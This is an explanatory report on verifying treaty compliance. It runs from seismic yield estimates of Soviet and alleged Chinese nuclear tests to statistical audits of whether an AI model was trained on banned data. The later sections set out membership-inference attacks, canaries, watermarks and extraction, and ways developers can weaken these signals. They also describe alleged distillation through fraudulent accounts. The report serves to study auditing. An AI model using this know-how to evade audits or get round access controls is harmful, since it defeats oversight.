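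### What a factor of two means

In 1987 the US Defense Department told two Senate committees that seismic estimates of Soviet tests had an uncertainty of about a factor of two. "With 95 percent probability", a test it estimated at 150 kt could have a true yield as high as 300 kt or as low as 75 kt. Senators could easily have concluded that the Soviet Union was free to test at twice the 150 kt limit.

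The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) called it misleading to describe a 150 kt estimate only as a range from 75 to 300 kt. That range covers 95% of the likely values, but half of them lie between 118 and 190 kt. The chance that a 300 kt explosion would register as 150 kt or less is under 1 in 40. The report put the chance that two such explosions would both register that low at about 1 in 1,600, and the chance for three at about 1 in 64,000.

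The last two figures are too reassuring. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the errors on the tests are independent, but the same report attributes most of the uncertainty at the Soviet site to systematic error, which affects every test in the same direction. If the Americans subtracted too much for the bias, they would have underestimated all three oversized tests. To exploit this, however, the Soviet Union would have had to know that the American estimates were too low, and by how much.

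Uncertainty also means that a yield estimate below the 150 kt limit doesn't prove compliance. If nothing else is known about the test estimated at 117 kt, an uncertainty factor of two leaves about a 24% chance that it exceeded the limit. With a factor of 1.3, which seismologists achieved at Nevada, that chance falls to about 3%.

### "Likely violation"

From 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty, and repeated the finding in March 1987. Its main evidence was that several Soviet tests had clearly larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt, and that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the signing, as if the Soviet Union had respected the limit at first and then abandoned it.

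Many seismologists thought the bias explained the first point. Evernden and Marsh (1987), a government geophysicist and a defence analyst, traced it to differences in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Several official scientific panels had recommended a larger correction, and the government had increased the one it used more than once. The second point had other possible explanations, such as a decision to move large tests from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

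Seismologists checked the P-wave estimates against surface waves, which travel along the ground and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. They found an offset of 0.3 to 0.4 units between the two countries' sites. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated that the six largest Kazakhstan tests of 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kt from P waves alone, and 150 kt when they added surface waves where available. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had chosen 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave consistent. With a correction of 0.25, the P-wave average would have been about 200 kt.

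Not all of the US government's experts supported its finding of a likely Soviet violation. On 26 February 1987, Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told a Senate committee that statistical studies of the whole series of tests pointed to a Soviet yield limit consistent with 150 kt. Less than two weeks later, the President again reported a likely violation.

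### Violations that chance produces

Even with a perfect correction for the bias, some legal tests would have appeared to exceed the limit. If a state tests at exactly 150 kt, random error puts about half its estimates above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union held 20 tests at 150 kt, and the estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty, there would be a 92% chance that at least one estimate was 225 kt or more. Each test has roughly a 12% chance of such an estimate, so two or three of the 20 would probably have one.

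With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150 kt limit. Under the same method, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. The US government could determine the true yields of its own tests to within about 10% from their radioactive products, so this comparison was the best available evidence of the method's false-positive rate and worth making before accusing another state.

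Weapon designers can also misjudge a device's yield, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. A single reading above the limit was therefore not enough to establish a violation.

It is harder to settle how far above the 150 kt limit an estimate must be to indicate a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7. It suggested that an estimate of 180 to 190 kt would justify concluding that a violation was likely. That threshold is too low for a method with a factor-of-two uncertainty, because by the report's figures a quarter of tests at exactly 150 kt would produce estimates above 190 kt. It suits a method with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3,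 for which only about one in 40 such tests would produce estimates above 195 kt.

In 1974 the United States considered accuracy within a factor of two adequate, but by the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3. Many critics suspected that it had chosen the new figure because an on-site method it was promoting could achieve it. Having a more accurate method is a good reason to ask for more accurate measurements, but it does not make a violation more dangerous or more likely.

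### The joint experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test the calibration directly. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk.

The American method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and larger explosions drive faster shock waves, so the rate of shortening indicates the yield. The measurement does not depend on how waves travel through the Earth's mantle, so the bias cannot affect it. But for a test near 150 kt, misjudging the distance between cable and bomb by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

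Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kt from its seismic waves. They used calibration curves derived before the experiment, so they could not have adjusted the curves to fit the result. On-site cable measurements also put the test within the treaty limit. The formula used for Nevada tests, uncorrected, would have given a yield of about 360 kt, an error the cable measurements would clearly have shown.

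One explosion could not calibrate the whole Soviet site. Even within one part of it, the bias varied by about 0.07 units, enough to change an estimate by roughly a quarter. But the experiment strengthened the case for the larger correction, and so the case that the disputed tests had been legal. It also led to a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kt. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test.

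### The vocabulary of American compliance reports

US administrations have used several phrases, including "likely violation," in reports on other states' compliance. The reports gave no probabilities for these phrases, so readers have to infer their strength from how officials used them.

| Phrase | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| "violation" | A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, from 1985 | The government treats both the facts and the law as settled |
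| "almost certainly" a violation | The same radar, in 1984 | Little doubt remains |
| "probable violation", "likely violation" | Suspected deployment of banned SS-16 missiles; nuclear tests above 150 kt | A breach is more likely than not, but the evidence is ambiguous |
| "raise concerns" | Activity at China's Lop Nur test site, in April 2020 | Unexplained conduct, with no finding of a breach |

The phrases grade the government's certainty rather than the seriousness of the breach, and they combine doubt about the facts with doubt about the law. At Krasnoyarsk, satellites had photographed the radar, and the argument was about whether its purpose made it illegal. In the nuclear testing dispute, the limit was clear but the yields of the tests were uncertain. A government judging an accusation needs to know which kind of doubt remains, because new measurements can resolve only doubt about the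 facts.

The testing finding was also ambiguous because it covered "a number of tests" together. Suppose ten tests each had a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of one another. The chance that at least one did would be about 89%, even though each test was probably legal. An official could honestly call a violation likely, and a reader could wrongly conclude that all ten tests exceeded the limit.

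The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke a treaty, but no similar admission followed about nuclear tests. Reagan's government mostly used its finding about Soviet nuclear tests to demand better measurements. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, because the demand would have done little harm if the accusation was false.

### Who judges under the complete ban

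The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Seismologists therefore no longer have to decide whether a test exceeded a limit, but they must recognise very small tests. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs more than 300 monitoring facilities, which record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Its data centre in Vienna locates events, filters out those that look natural, and sends the results to the member states, which judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

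Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a violation will be able to demand an explanation from another state, which must reply within 48 hours. It will also be able to request an on-site inspection, based on the organisation's data, intelligence the requesting state has lawfully gathered, or both. The 51-member Executive Council must then decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 members must vote for the inspection. Negotiators first proposed a simple majority, then raised the number to satisfy China.

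The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members to approve an on-site inspection. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can stop an inspection by abstaining, whereas abstentions cannot stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 30-vote rule protects states from harassment on thin evidence, but it also lets a violator with enough allies block an inspection without persuading anyone that it is innocent. The treaty sets no standard of proof for the delegates, although their vote decides only whether to inspect.

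None of this can happen yet, because 44 named states must ratify the treaty first and several, including the United States and China, have not.

### The tremor of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, called it a "yield-producing" explosion, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Yeaw said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts, and that he saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion.

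The American officials said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling weakens low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of up to 70, but high-frequency waves by a factor of only about 7 to 10. The table applies the Kazakhstan formula to a magnitude of 2.75 under three assumptions. The yields are rough estimates because the formula was derived from much larger explosions at another site.

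| Assumption about the cavity | Implied yield |
|---|---|
| No cavity, hard rock | 5 tonnes |
| Cavity weakens the waves 10 times | 120 tonnes |
| Cavity weakens the waves 70 times | 1,600 tonnes |

As in the 1980s, the same seismic magnitude is consistent with very different yields, and in this case the largest possible yield is about 300 times the smallest. Decoupling would explain how a significant test could produce such a weak signal, but a weak signal is not evidence of decoupling, since most weak signals have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

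The CTBTO, whose station had picked up the signal, did not endorse the accusation. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can detect events consistent with nuclear explosions of 500 tonnes or more, and these were far below that level, so "with this data alone" the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. On the Kazakhstan formula, an unmuffled 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and produce waves about 30 times as high as those recorded. Floyd's statement does not rule out a Chinese test, because a well-muffled explosion could fall below the network's threshold. The single explosion Yeaw alleged does not by itself explain the second event. Rock may have collapsed after a blast, but two small earthquakes in quick succession are also common.

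Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, found that the ratios between the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so he thought a natural event was also possible. "We can't really confirm or deny" a nuclear test, he said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Rombach and Wirth also treat the accusation against China as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a German policy analysis.

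Proving that an explosion occurred would not prove that it was nuclear. Khalturin and colleagues saw no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in how efficiently the best-placed ones produce seismic waves. Nuclear powers also carry out subcritical tests, which use conventional explosives on small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. According to NPR, the United States conducts these tests in tunnels at its old test site, and satellite images show that China has been expanding its facilities at Lop Nur. One would expect such expansion whether China was preparing lawful or unlawful experiments.

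China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would restart, which gave his officials a motive to find that others were already testing. That motive is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but not to reject it. Outsiders cannot check all of it, because the US government has not fully published the additional data Yeaw referred to. The public evidence justifies a request for clarification, but not Yeaw's near-certainty.

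An inspection soon after the event could have looked for radioactive xenon, a gas that may seep from an underground nuclear explosion. The form of xenon most often used for this loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so none would be left now. Longer-lived radioactive traces would remain underground, and inspectors could drill for them if China let them in.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing China is accused of. The experiment should show more clearly what a muffled blast looks like on a seismograph. But the rock and the cavity may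 be different at Lop Nur, which is the same difficulty as applying the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union resolved that difficulty in 1988 by letting American scientists measure an explosion at its own site. China has no comparable reason to agree, because a joint calibration would require an explosion at Lop Nur and the evidence against China is weak enough to deny.

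## What a statistical test can show about a model's training data

A state that accuses a rival of training an AI model on prohibited data cannot measure how often its statistical test would wrongly flag a developer, because it cannot build versions of the rival's model trained without that data. American seismologists had a similar problem with the Soviet nuclear test site, but they were able to measure an explosion there, and only then could they be sure of their yield formula.

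Suppose an agreement bans training on a restricted archive of laboratory records about dangerous viruses. The accusing state has a copy of the archive and can query the rival state's finished model.

### Loss, threshold and null hypothesis

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the start of a record, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss for the actual next token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 3.0 at 5%. The model's loss on the record is the average loss over all its tokens.

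Training reduces a model's loss on its training texts, so a low loss on a text is a sign that it was among them. In the simplest membership test, the verifier accuses the developer if the loss falls below a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer false accusations but also detects fewer violations. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate at 1% and report the detection probability at that setting, which would be 1% for random guessing.

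Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A standard safety warning has a low loss in almost any model. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model, a similar model trained without the text.

The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the record. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, find this too vague, because many different training sets leave out the record. They make it precise by imagining that the developer has collected the record and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the model if the developer deleted the record, and the detection probability is how often it would flag the model if the developer kept it.

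### Why outsiders cannot measure the false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues use this definition to argue that a membership test on ordinary data cannot prove what a developer trained on:

1. A positive result is convincing only if the accuser can show that the test rarely flags an innocent developer.
2. Measuring that rate requires models trained in the same way but without the disputed data.
3. No outsider can produce such models for a large commercial system, because outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and repeating the training would cost too much.
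4. Texts known to be outside the training data cannot replace the missing models, because they differ from the disputed texts in other ways.

The false-positive rate is therefore unknown, and the developer can plausibly deny the accusation.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Accusers often have texts that the developer cannot have used, but the easiest to find were written after the developer stopped collecting data. These mention newer events, so a test that seems to detect training may only be detecting the age of the texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting classifier that separated Wikipedia articles written before 2017 from articles written in 2023 or later. It caught 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false-positive rate without using any language model, and far outperformed the best membership test on the same articles.

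Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date differ less, but using only these leaves the accuser few texts to test, and the developer may have copied that source long before the cutoff. Unpublished drafts are a flawed comparison because a model can learn details of the published version from other sources. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne as likely as Harry Potter, a model trained without her novels would give "Harry Potter" the higher probability, because reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites repeat the name.

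The existing model may also be unrepresentative of the models the developer could have trained. Suppose half the possible models trained without a particular record would happen to have a low loss on it. A test that treats low loss as evidence of training would then have a 50% false-positive rate for that record, but an estimate based on the existing model's loss on other records could be near zero.

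### Replies based on ranking

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, do without retrained models. They give each document a score, with higher scores for stronger signs of training, and rank the suspect document among documents known to be outside the training data:

p = (1 + number of outside documents that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of outside documents)

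If there are 999 outside documents and four score at least as high as the suspect one, p is 5 in 1,000. The paper proves that accusing whenever p is 1% or less produces a false accusation at most 1% of the time, provided that the outside documents and the innocent suspect documents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the expected pattern of scores. Ranking also deals with flukes, because the error rate is now an average over documents, and only 1% of them can rank in the top 1%.

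If the documents are not quite exchangeable, the false-positive rate can rise by as much as δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the mismatch. With a δ of 0.05, an accuser who tests at the 1% level can guarantee only that the rate is no higher than 6%. She cannot measure δ on the disputed model, because she does not know which suspect documents are innocent. Niu and colleagues have restated the objection as an exact condition, but an accuser still has to show that she meets it.

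Before sharing the virus archive with licensed laboratories, a state can hold back a randomly chosen half of the records. If the rival's model later has clearly lower losses on the shared half, neither the age nor the subject of the records can explain the difference. The Harry Potter problem is also smaller for restricted records, since few websites will have quoted them. If the whole archive is already public, it is too late to make such a split.

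Niu and colleagues also tune their score on documents whose status the auditor knows, perhaps with the developer's help. A hostile developer would not help, but the accuser could tune the score on another model. This would preserve the limit on false accusations, though it might make the test less sensitive.

### How much the tests detect

A low rate of false accusations is of little use if the test misses nearly every violation. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. It was unclear whether the tests were poor or the models kept too little trace of any one text.

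Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried one of the strongest known tests of whether a text was in a model's training data (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used 128 of these models as references in each test. Under realistic training conditions, the test scored a training text above an unused one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

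Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had released with its training data and the order in which the training used them. They repeated a late stage of the training, covering 50 billion tokens, and inserted 7,814 documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of documents similar in type, length and difficulty. The institute's own model, trained without the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

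For documents new to the model, inserting a document into the training data once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its partner document. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that one document's gain was rarely enough to tell whether it had been inserted.

Training texts are easier to detect after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised set of texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a model gives the correct token an unusually high probability even when it predicts a different one.

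| Test | Model and texts | Detection probability at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six published tests (Wang and colleagues) | Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, general training texts | 0.6–2.5% |
| Comparison with the twin (Banaei and colleagues) | OLMo 2, documents inserted once | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for noise within each document | OLMo 2, documents inserted once | 8.8% |
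| Comparison with the twin (Banaei and colleagues) | OLMo 2, scientific papers inserted eight times | 79% |
| Wrongly predicted tokens (Ilić and colleagues) | GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 66.3% |

The 79% figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. Still, a developer that fine-tunes on the virus archive, or repeats it many times in training, is probably much more likely to be detected than one that mixes it once into trillions of other tokens.

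A low detection probability also weakens a positive result. If a test flags 3.8% of training texts and 1% of other texts, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by only 3.8. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if 0.2% of the screened documents were training texts, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. They also drew up lists of suspect documents under a rule that limits false accusations to 5% of a list on average. Under this rule, the basic comparison with the twin named no documents, even when half the candidates were training texts.

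An agreement would more likely ban an archive than a single document, and tests on collections are much stronger. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-positive rate. An outsider with only the version of the model saved before the final stage would need 87 pairs for the same result.

These figures assume a fair comparison between similar kinds of text. The researchers also compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly identified the papers as training texts, because training on some scientific papers had improved the model's predictions of others. Adding more papers would not correct this error, which could lead to a finding against a developer that had lawfully trained on published virology.

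### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

An accuser can avoid the comparison problem by making a random choice before the data leave her control. Suppose the archive's keepers generate 1,000 random strings of characters, draw one at random as the canary and write it into a record. Later they compute the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them. If the developer did not train on the canary, nothing distinguishes it from the 999 unused strings, so it is equally likely to land in any position. Its chance of ranking first is 1 in 1,000, and its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of a false positive is at most the number of ranks accepted as evidence of training divided by the number of candidates. This holds whatever else the developer trained on, so the accuser does not have to retrain anything.

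If the keepers draw three canaries independently and each ranks in the top ten of its own 1,000 candidates, the chance of this happening under the null hypothesis is (10 ÷ 1,000)³, or one in a million.

That figure is valid only if the accuser fixed the three canaries and the top-ten rule beforehand. If she planted 100 canaries and reported the best three, the chance of at least three landing in the top ten by luck would be about 8%. She could also cheat by looking at the ranking and then declaring the top string to be the canary. She can rule this out by depositing the candidate lists and the draws with a neutral body before she releases the data.

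Most existing data contain no planted canaries, but some contain random strings that can serve the same purpose. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses shortened web addresses and cryptographic hashes, fixed-length codes that software computes from a file. The rules for producing such strings are public, so an auditor can generate unlimited alternatives afterwards and rank the real string among them. The paper reports no false positives on models with known training data. A string that other websites have copied is weaker evidence, because the developer may have collected it from one of them.

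A watermark spreads the random choice across a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the keepers reword the text to use slightly more green ones. A model trained on the text then tends to produce slightly more green tokens itself. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 560 are green. If each token were equally likely to be either colour, the chance of 560 or more would be about 1 in 12,000. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection is possible when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a version in which the auditor compares the key she used with other keys. A model that was not trained on the text should not favour any of them. Rewording suits reports and articles, but it would corrupt a gene sequence or a table of measurements.

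Verbatim extraction needs no preparation by the accuser, who gives the model a short prompt and checks whether it reproduces a long passage of the archive. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false positive as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible choices at each token, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and 1,000 prompts would give a chance of about one in a trillion. Nobody can count plausible continuations exactly, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The estimate fails if the prompt contains the answer, if the text is a predictable sequence such as "5 6 7 8", or if other sources have quoted the passage. A failed extraction proves little, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and the success of membership tests.

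A developer can weaken all these signals. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model. At a fairly strict setting (ε = 1), a test with a 1% false-positive rate could detect a given record at most about 2.7% of the time. Later training also weakens the signal. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage. Developers can also paraphrase the data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) shows that the leading membership tests became much less accurate when models were fine-tuned on paraphrases that kept the meaning.

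### From influence to breach

A successful canary test shows that the canary influenced the model, but not how it entered the training data. The developer may have copied the archive, bought a mixed dataset from a supplier, collected a leaked copy from a public website, or built on another company's model that had already been trained on the data. Tests without canaries show even less. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that standard audits confuse training on a particular record with training on similar material, so a positive score alone cannot prove that the model was trained on that record.

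The table sets out what an accuser might have to establish, depending on how the agreement defines a breach.

| Question | What a positive canary test contributes | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the archive influence the model? | Strong evidence, with a known false-positive rate | Training data and logs |
| Did this developer use the archive itself? | Little | Download logs, supplier contracts, the history of any base model |
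| Did the developer know? | Almost nothing | Internal messages, warnings, data-filter settings |
| Did the training take place after the ban began? | Only that it took place after the canary's release | Dated logs and saved versions of the model |
| Is the state responsible? | Nothing | Ownership, orders, its response to earlier warnings |

The keepers can learn more about how the data reached the model by putting a different canary into each laboratory's copy. If the canary from laboratory C turns up in the model, the data probably came from that copy. Impurities linked the sarin at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stockpile in a similar way. The canary can help identify the source, but it can't show whether someone at the laboratory sold the data, lost it or had it stolen.

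The wording of the agreement determines how much this gap matters. If it bans any model trained on the archive, whatever the developer knew, a strong canary result would come close to proving a breach. If it bans only knowing use, the accuser also needs evidence that the developer knew. States could narrow the gap by requiring developers to check their data and record its sources. An unexplained canary would then be good evidence that the developer had failed to do so, even if nobody could prove intent.

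### Who runs the test, and how each side can attack it

To rank canaries, an auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of a chosen text, which is available from some public interfaces or from a copy of the model. If the developer's service returns only generated text, the auditor is mostly limited to extraction and to watermark tests designed for such access. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents such a test with a provable limit on false positives and demonstrates it on fine-tuned models. The most realistic situation, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), is one in which the auditor has a single finished model and cannot train others for comparison.

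The accusing state could test the public service itself, but the accused could reasonably ask whether the accuser drew the canaries at random and sealed the list, how many canaries and models it tested, and whether the canary had ever appeared outside the restricted archive. The accuser might even have hidden the canary on public web pages for the accused state's data-collection software to find. The accuser can answer the first question with a sealed list and the second with a full register of tests. The third is harder to answer because nobody can prove that a canary never leaked.

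If the accused developer ran the test and reported a negative result, the accuser would also object. The developer might have tested a different version of the model, or set the service to give misleading answers about strings it recognised. It might also have deleted odd-looking strings, including the canary, from the archive before training on the rest, which would still be a violation.

A neutral laboratory holding a sealed copy of the model could meet most of these objections. It would receive the real canaries mixed with unused strings, without knowing which were which, much as the OPCW's laboratories receive unlabelled samples. It could also run the same test on a model finished before the keepers created the canaries. A positive result would mean the procedure was faulty, because that model cannot have been trained on them. To check that it had the right model, the laboratory could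 compare the sealed copy's answers with those of the public service. These steps would not reveal whether the developer had filtered out the canaries, which would have to be checked in the training records.

### Training records and inspections

Ertan and colleagues note that in Bartz v. Anthropic, a 2025 American copyright case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Records can show things that a test cannot, such as who obtained the data and when.

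Inspectors with access to the training data can search it directly. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's data for passages of 40 or more words that matched their documents. They found and replaced 156 overlapping documents, but acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

A dishonest developer would leave the archive out of the records it hands over. Inspectors could check for this by taking a saved version of the model, repeating the next stage of training on the declared data and comparing the result with the developer's next version. The two should nearly match if the declaration is complete. Otherwise, inspectors can test the archive using their retrained model as the reference model that outsiders lack.

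The OLMo 2 experiment suggests that such a comparison could work. The Allen Institute released three runs of this stage with different random seeds, which set the order of the data. On texts that neither run had used, the scores of two of these models differed by only 0.0001 per token on average. Banaei and colleagues replaced 0.135% of the tokens in their run, and the scores of the partner documents they had held out shifted by 0.0243. An inspector might therefore notice undeclared data without knowing exactly which documents to look for. However, scientific papers made up about 90% of the inserted text, and differences in hardware may have caused part of the shift.

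Cost limits this kind of inspection. The researchers could not afford to repeat the model's earlier training on four trillion tokens, and the largest commercial models need far more computing power. Inspectors could instead repeat a random selection of stages. If the training had 100 stages and the archive affected five, checking 13 would give an even chance of catching at least one, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use. The developer would have to keep the saved model versions, data and settings for every stage.

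A developer's refusal to grant such access may prove little, as in the cod dispute. An innocent developer that has deleted its records cannot show where a canary came from, even if it wants to.

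## Allegations already made about training data

No well-known treaty forbids developers to train an AI model on a particular kind of data, so states have not yet had a dispute like the one over the virus archive. The nearest real cases are American accusations, starting in January 2025, that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The rules allegedly broken are mostly companies' terms of service, and the accusers relied mainly on records of who had used the American models, not on statistical tests of the Chinese ones.

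### Existing rules and proposals

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an international rule on training data, because it binds 27 states. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on and respect copyright holders' opt-outs. The European Commission enforces this against companies, so a breach would not create a dispute between states.

Controls on dangerous biological data are mostly voluntary or national. When the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its Evo 2 model on DNA sequences, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Some biosecurity researchers want to grade pathogen data by risk, much as laboratories have safety levels, so that only vetted users could obtain the most dangerous kinds. Since April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China and five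 other countries from its restricted databases, which mostly hold data on human health and genetics. Limits on access are easier to enforce than limits on training, because a database's keepers know who has access and can give each user a different canary.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release, human control of the technology, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that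 use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not list training data among the subjects of the dialogue or the Shenzhen meeting.

### DeepSeek and the outputs on the web

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

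In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at a far lower reported cost. Within days OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial", but neither published it.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer that September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be certain that this was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's outputs.

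This explanation also weakens any case that relies on similarities between models' outputs. In March 2025 the text-detection company Copyleaks reported that its software attributed about 74% of a sample of R1's writing to OpenAI's models. Even if such software rarely mislabels OpenAI's texts, its results cannot show whether R1 learned that style from OpenAI's service, a purchased dataset or the web.

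### Counting exchanges

In February 2026 American companies made claims about traffic to their own services. OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect outputs, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed claim. It alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of these exchanges.

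Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese developers, attributed the campaigns to them "with high confidence", and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are those counts divided by the number of days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
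| Moonshot AI | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

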